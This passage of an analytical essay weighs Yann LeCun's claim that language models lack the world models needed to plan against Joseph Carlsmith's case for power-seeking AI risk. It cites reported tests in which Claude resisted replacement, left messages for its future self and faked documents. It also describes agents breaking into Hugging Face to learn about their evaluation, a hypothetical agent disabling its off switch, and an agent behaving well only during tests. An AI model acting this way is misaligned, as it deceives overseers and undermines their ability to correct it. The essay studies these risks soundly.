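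Either version would need new combinations of rules, because an agent that had memorised a solution could write it out without any feedback. The researchers could also delete the agent's notes between the opening levels and the test, or change one of the rules in them, to find out where it keeps its model. Asking the agent to predict the next position for moves it did not choose would test its model more directly, and a program could check each answer because the games are deterministic. People should take the same tests, since they would also make more mistakes if they had to plan 30 moves without seeing the results.

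## Which kind of world model the argument about danger needs

LeCun thinks language models do not threaten human survival, partly because he claims they cannot predict the results of their actions. Joseph Carlsmith, a researcher who argues that AI could one day take control away from humanity, also makes planning with a model of the world central to his argument. Neither argument depends on whether a probe can find a board or a map in a language model.

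### LeCun's argument

LeCun set out the argument in a debate with Adam Brown, a physicist at Google DeepMind, in Pioneer Works' *Do LLMs Understand?* (2025). The Decoder reports his view that AI becomes dangerous only if systems become autonomous, and that language models pose no existential threat at present because they cannot truly plan. He explained why they can't plan at Davos in January 2026. According to Stellar Moments' *Yann LeCun* (2026), he asked how a system could plan a sequence of actions if it can't predict their consequences. The whole argument is then:

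1. Only an autonomous system that plans its own actions could cause an existential catastrophe.
2. A system can plan only if it has an action-conditioned model.
3. Language models have no such model.
4. So language models pose no existential threat at present.

While he was still at Meta, LeCun called worries about an existential threat "complete B.S." because language models lack basic capabilities, according to a TechCrunch report summarised in Longterm Wiki's *Meta's Yann LeCun Says Worries About AI's Existential Threat Are 'Complete B.S.'*. He repeated the view in an October interview with Fortune, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026).

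The conclusion applies only to existential threats and only to the present. In LeCun and Manyika's *Learning Abstractions* (2026), a published conversation, LeCun says he has no doubt that machines will one day match people in every domain.

LeCun also has reasons for optimism that don't depend on world models. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun* (2024), he argues that AI will improve gradually, which gives people time to add and correct safeguards. He thinks a desire to dominate has to be hardwired, as it is in baboons but not in orangutans, and that well-behaved systems could police any that went rogue. Proof that language models can plan would refute the third premise but not these arguments.

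### Accidents and takeovers

In April 2026, LeCun said at Brown University that producing actions without being able to predict their consequences "might be dangerous", according to the university. In an earlier interview at Davos, he called agents built on language models "a recipe for disaster" but dismissed existential scenarios as "BS".

These statements are compatible because they are about different kinds of harm. Suppose a company tells an agent to free up space on a server, and the agent deletes a folder containing the only copy of the payroll records. An agent with an accurate world model would have predicted that nobody could restore the folder. An agent without one is more likely to cause this accident, but less likely to succeed in copying itself to another server, hiding the copy and waiting for a good moment to use it. According to the Taiwanese news site 鉅亨網, LeCun calls language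 models inherently unsafe and points to similar accidents in which coding agents wiped hard drives.

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) makes the same distinction. Contamination from a nuclear meltdown is hard to clean up but passive, while an agent seeking power would work against the people trying to stop it. Carlsmith thinks the harm from systems that don't seek power is easier to contain, because it depends on the power they already have and they won't fight to keep it.

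LeCun's two claims are therefore consistent only if people don't put unreliable agents in charge of anything where a single accident would be a catastrophe. An agent that runs a laboratory full of dangerous pathogens could do far more damage by accident than one that tidies folders, even if both predict equally badly.

LeCun explains this year's intrusions by AI agents as accidents too. In *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*, Constantin (2026) reports that LeCun blamed leaky sandboxes, the isolated environments in which companies test agents. A leak explains how the agents could reach real systems, but not how they chose useful actions once they were out.

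### Whether catastrophe needs a planner

The first premise is false if it covers harm that people intend. Someone who wants to build a weapon can ask a language model for technical advice and do the planning himself. LeCun addresses misuse separately. He said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that a hostile government's persuasive AI would have to get past each citizen's own AI assistant, which would treat its messages like spam. This is a reasonable defense against messages, which an assistant can read first, but a poor one against a pathogen, because an assistant can't keep a virus from infecting people.

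The premise is much more plausible when nobody intends the harm, and Carlsmith accepts a similar one. He considers power-seeking the most salient route from unintended AI behaviour to an existential catastrophe, because people would probably notice and correct other failures before they grew that large.

The second premise is true by definition if planning means comparing the predicted results of alternatives. But a system can pursue a goal without planning in this sense. LeCun's 2022 paper described how an agent could train a reactive policy to choose the actions its planning had found. A language model could similarly learn people's plans from text. For example, it could write a false invoice because that is the next step in the accounts of fraud it was trained on.

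Brown replied to LeCun by warning of *agentic misalignment*, in which AI systems develop their own goals and deceive people. According to Thoughtful Technologist's *Do LLMs Understand?*, a set of automatically generated notes on the debate, he cited tests by Anthropic in which its model Claude resisted replacement, left messages for its future self and faked documents. A faked document is useful only if someone believes it, so Claude may have predicted how a reader would react. Or it may have imitated stories about scheming machines. The document could do the same damage either way, so LeCun's argument doesn't rule out deliberate harm on this scale.

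LeCun's argument is better at ruling out a takeover. There are no records of successful AI takeovers to imitate, and people would change their behaviour in response to an attempt. An agent couldn't rely on trial and error, because an early failure would warn people, and a small chance of error at each step adds up over a long scheme. The competence theorem also supports him, since it links success at many long goals to an accurate model of what actions do. His second premise is therefore fairly well supported for a long scheme against people who resist, but not for fraud or blackmail, which people have committed and described many times.

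### Whether language models lack the model

The board inside Othello-GPT and the map in Llama 2 do not refute LeCun's third premise. Both can be decoded, and Othello-GPT also uses its board, but the premise is about predicting the results of possible actions. Failures of coherence don't support the premise either, because a model that is wrong in some places can still predict well in others.

In simulation tests, a 7-billion-parameter language model trained on logs predicted several text environments well enough for agents to solve tasks inside its predictions. LeCun's claim in Gamble's *AI for the Real World* that language models are "completely incapable" of predicting the consequences of their actions is therefore too strong. However, the 7-billion-parameter model had special training, and larger models without that training did worse.

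According to 鉅亨網, LeCun also makes a subtler version of the claim, that a language model can describe what might happen after an action, but only by reproducing patterns in its training data. He says that when it reasons in writing, it compares which text sounds more like a good plan, without working out how the world would change. If he is right, the model's predictions should fail in unfamiliar cases, or its choices should not depend on them. A model that predicts accurately in unfamiliar cases and bases its choices on those predictions can plan a harmful action, whether or not LeCun would call the process simulation.

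His more careful statements are about a narrower class of systems. In the conversation with Manyika, he says that a "pure LLM" does no search, but that some systems do a very primitive form of it by generating many candidate answers and using a separate network to pick the best. The agents that worry people write out long chains of reasoning, keep notes and run programs, so they are not pure language models in his sense. A limit on what the network can do in a single pass isn't necessarily a limit on the whole system.

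Much of LeCun's evidence concerns the physical world. In the debate he pointed out that no robot can clear a dinner table or load a dishwasher. Columbia Engineering quotes him as saying existing systems "don't understand the world as well as a housecat". He also says that the largest language models train on about 30 trillion words, which would take a person half a million years to read, but that a four-year-old has already taken in about as much data through the eyes.

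This is a good argument about robots, but it applies much less to agents that work on computers. A written description of a dishwasher leaves out its shapes, weights and friction, but an agent on a computer works mostly with file listings, source code and error messages, which are already text. According to Gamble, LeCun partly accepts this and makes an exception for coding and mathematics, where manipulating symbols is itself "kind of the substrate of reasoning". Hacking mostly involves code, and Carlsmith lists it among the skills that could give an AI system power.

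LeCun could reply that coding agents succeed through feedback, without foresight. According to 鉅亨網, he considers coding the area where language models are most reliable, because people can check the code afterwards. The argument about feedback works when an agent can run a program privately and repeatedly. It is less convincing for an intrusion, where failed attempts may leave traces that alert the defenders.

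People are an intermediate case. Text contains far more about how people bargain, lie and respond to threats than about how plates slide off a table, but written accounts are selective, and models that simulate users tend to be too cooperative. Models can also miss obvious consequences even in plain text. In one of LeCun's own examples, when asked whether to walk to a car wash 100 metres away, many models recommended walking, although the car has to be there too. The models may be unable to predict what happens to a car left at home, or they may have been able to predict it but not used the prediction. General models have failed in the second way with grids, which they represented but did not use.

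Physical limits still matter for the scale of a catastrophe. A system that can't repair a power line or build a chip depends on people to do it, so someone defending LeCun could argue that it could never permanently disempower them. Opponents can answer that the system could pay or deceive people into doing the physical work. That would require a good model of people rather than of physical objects, and there is little evidence on whether language models have one.

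### Carlsmith's conditions

Carlsmith wrote his report for Open Philanthropy, an organisation that funds research and charitable work. He divides the case for worry into six claims about the years up to 2070:

1. It will become possible and affordable to build AI systems with three particular properties.
2. People will have strong incentives to build and use them.
3. Systems that never seek power in unintended ways will be much harder to build than systems that do but still look attractive to use.
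4. Some of the systems in use will seek power and do serious damage, perhaps over a trillion dollars' worth.
5. This will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe.

The first property is *advanced capability*, which means outperforming the best people at some tasks that bring power, such as research, strategy, hacking or persuasion. The second is *agentic planning*, which means making and carrying out plans to pursue objectives, based on models of the world. The third is *strategic awareness*, which means that the models the system plans with represent fairly accurately what would happen if it gained or kept power over people and its surroundings.

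The last two properties matter because power is useful for almost any objective. Suppose an agent's task is to keep a website online for a year. Money for more servers, an administrator's password and protection from being switched off would all help. To seek these things, the agent must be able to plan, and its model must include their effects, but it doesn't need to value power or want to dominate anyone. Carlsmith's argument therefore requires an action-conditioned model, as LeCun's does, and the model must cover more than a game or a folder of files.

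Carlsmith gave the first claim a probability of about 65% and the whole argument about 5%, which he raised to more than 10% in 2022. His original figures imply that, if the first claim is true, the other five together have a probability of about 8%. So proof in 2021 that systems with these properties were coming would have raised his estimate only to about 8%, while proof that they were impossible would have lowered it to zero.

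LeCun's third premise challenges the first claim, but only for language models. He expects another approach to produce systems that plan with world models, and Stellar Moments reports that he expects human-level AI within ten years, long before 2070. For the longer term, LeCun and Carlsmith therefore disagree mainly about whether people can control such systems.

### "Close enough" to a planner

Carlsmith describes a typical agentic planner as a system that has an internal model of how its actions lead to outcomes and selects actions whose outcomes rate highly by its own criteria. But his definition also covers any system that does something "close enough" to this to justify predicting its behaviour in the same way, whatever its algorithms or the form of its representations. A system could therefore count as a planner even if a probe found no world state in it. A large set of fallible local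 rules, like those in Othello-GPT, could also qualify if together they produced the choices of a planner.

Good behaviour so far is still not enough to meet the standard. Carlsmith counts MuZero, a program that learns a model of a game and searches with it, as a planner, and he excludes thermostats and forest fires. He is undecided about AlphaStar, a program that plays StarCraft with complex strategies over long periods, because it may not represent the long-term consequences of its actions. If past behaviour were enough, AlphaStar would qualify. His hesitation makes sense if the standard also covers behaviour in situations that have not come up yet. If AlphaStar's strategies are only habits, someone who expects it to respond like a planner will be wrong when the game takes an unfamiliar turn.

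His condition is therefore closest to a coherent model used to choose actions. Behavioural tests in new situations are the most direct evidence for it. Probes and edits can help predict what a system will do in untested cases.

So even if LeCun is right that a language model contains no simulator of the world, a system built on one could still meet Carlsmith's condition. Carlsmith allows a planner to consist of interacting parts that are not planners themselves, and to plan only in some circumstances or only after someone has given it a task. An agent that keeps its rules for a game in written notes and calls a search program would count, because the world model can be in the network, the notes or the program.

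Carlsmith's condition about objectives excludes systems that only write plans. He says that a model completing the sentence "The following is a statement of an excellent business plan:" is not an agentic planner, because it isn't choosing its output to achieve anything. A language model could therefore predict the results of actions perfectly and pose no risk of seeking power. Yoshua Bengio has based a research programme on this distinction. *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution* proposes AI that aims to understand the world and has no goals to pursue in it, partly so that it can monitor agents that do. The proposal depends on keeping prediction separate from action, but companies now routinely run language models in loops with tools and a task.

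Language models also probably meet one part of strategic awareness, but the other part is less certain. Carlsmith's test is whether the system's models could answer questions such as what would happen if it tried to stop people from turning it off, about as well as people can. He judged that AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, fails because its model covers only the board. Chatbots can already discuss such questions sensibly in writing. But the system must also use the same model when it plans, and, as with the hidden grids, it may fail to.

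*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) replaces strategic awareness with a precondition that is easier to check, *situational awareness*. A system is situationally aware if it knows that it is an AI system and whether it is in training or in use. This is knowledge of a state and doesn't require predictions about actions. For example, a system could know that it was in a test without knowing how more computing power would help it.

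### Three routes to harm

The effect of a missing world model on the danger depends on how the harm comes about.

| Route to harm | World-model claim it needs | What the model must cover | Effect of lacking the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse: a person uses a model's knowledge to do harm | None of the four, though a coherent model gives better advice on unusual problems | The technical subject, such as chemistry or software | Lowers the risk somewhat, but the person can do the planning |
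| Accident by an agent | None to cause it, but an action-conditioned model helps to prevent it | Whatever the agent can change, such as files, purchases or machines | Raises the risk if the agent's access stays the same |
| Deliberate pursuit of a goal against people's wishes | An action-conditioned model used for planning, or behaviour close enough to that | Computer systems, the people who might intervene and the system's own position, plus the physical world for a lasting takeover | Lowers the risk, especially for long schemes that meet resistance |

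A model that stores facts is enough to help someone misuse it if they lack only those facts. If their difficulty is getting a procedure to work, they need an adviser that can predict what will happen when one step changes, so a model's lack of that ability limits misuse more.

A better model can cause more accidents in total, because companies give reliable agents more to do. If an improvement cuts an agent's accident rate from one in 100 actions to one in 1,000, but its owner then uses it for 50 times as many actions, it will cause five times as many accidents as before.

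A single incident can also be hard to classify as an accident or a deliberate act. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July appeared to be trying to find out how their evaluation worked, which points to the third route on a small scale. Researchers could check this by repeating the test in a simulated copy of the company, with some agents learning beforehand that its systems hold nothing about the scoring. If those agents broke in just as often, the prospect of learning about the scoring could not explain why they did it. If they didn't break in, their choice depended on a predicted result, as Carlsmith's condition requires.

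### Adding the missing model

LeCun wants to build agents that do predict the results of their actions, and he thinks this would make them safer. According to 鉅亨網, his *objective-driven* systems would simulate many possible sequences of actions, discard those that break a safety rule and choose the one that comes closest to the goal. In the notation of his 2022 paper, this can be written roughly as

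$$\min_{a[0],\ldots,a[T-1]} \ \sum_{t=1}^{T} C(s[t]) \quad \text{subject to} \quad s[t+1] = \mathrm{Pred}(s[t], a[t]), \quad G(s[t]) \le 0$$

where $C$ measures how far a state is from the goal and $G$ is positive in any state that breaks a rule. He says that such a system could not violate its rules by construction, unlike a language model, whose training only makes bad behaviour less likely.

But the rules apply to predicted states. Suppose one rule is that every file must always have at least one copy. The agent wants to delete a file from a laptop, and its model includes a second copy on a server, although that copy was lost last night. In the predicted state one copy remains and the rule holds, while in reality the deletion would leave none. LeCun accepts that the predictions or the cost function may be wrong, but argues that engineers can find and fix such errors more easily than those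 of a language model.

An accurate model makes accidents rarer, but it also gives the system the ability that LeCun argues language models lack. An objective-driven agent told to keep a website online could search through sequences of actions and find that disabling its off switch improves its chances. His point that a desire to dominate must be hardwired doesn't answer this, because the agent needs only the goal it was given. His guardrails would prevent it if the rule against interfering with the switch covered every way of doing so, but a search over many sequences is likely to find any way the rule leaves out.

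LeCun told the Lex Fridman Podcast that engineers will improve the rules step by step, as they did with jet engines, which took decades to become reliable. He calls it ridiculous to think that a slight mistake would kill everyone. This is a strong argument about accidents, since a faulty engine fails on the test bench in much the same way as it would in the air. It is weaker for a system that can predict what its engineers will do. A situationally aware agent could follow the rules during tests because it expects engineers to correct it if it breaks them, and the tests would then not show them what to fix.
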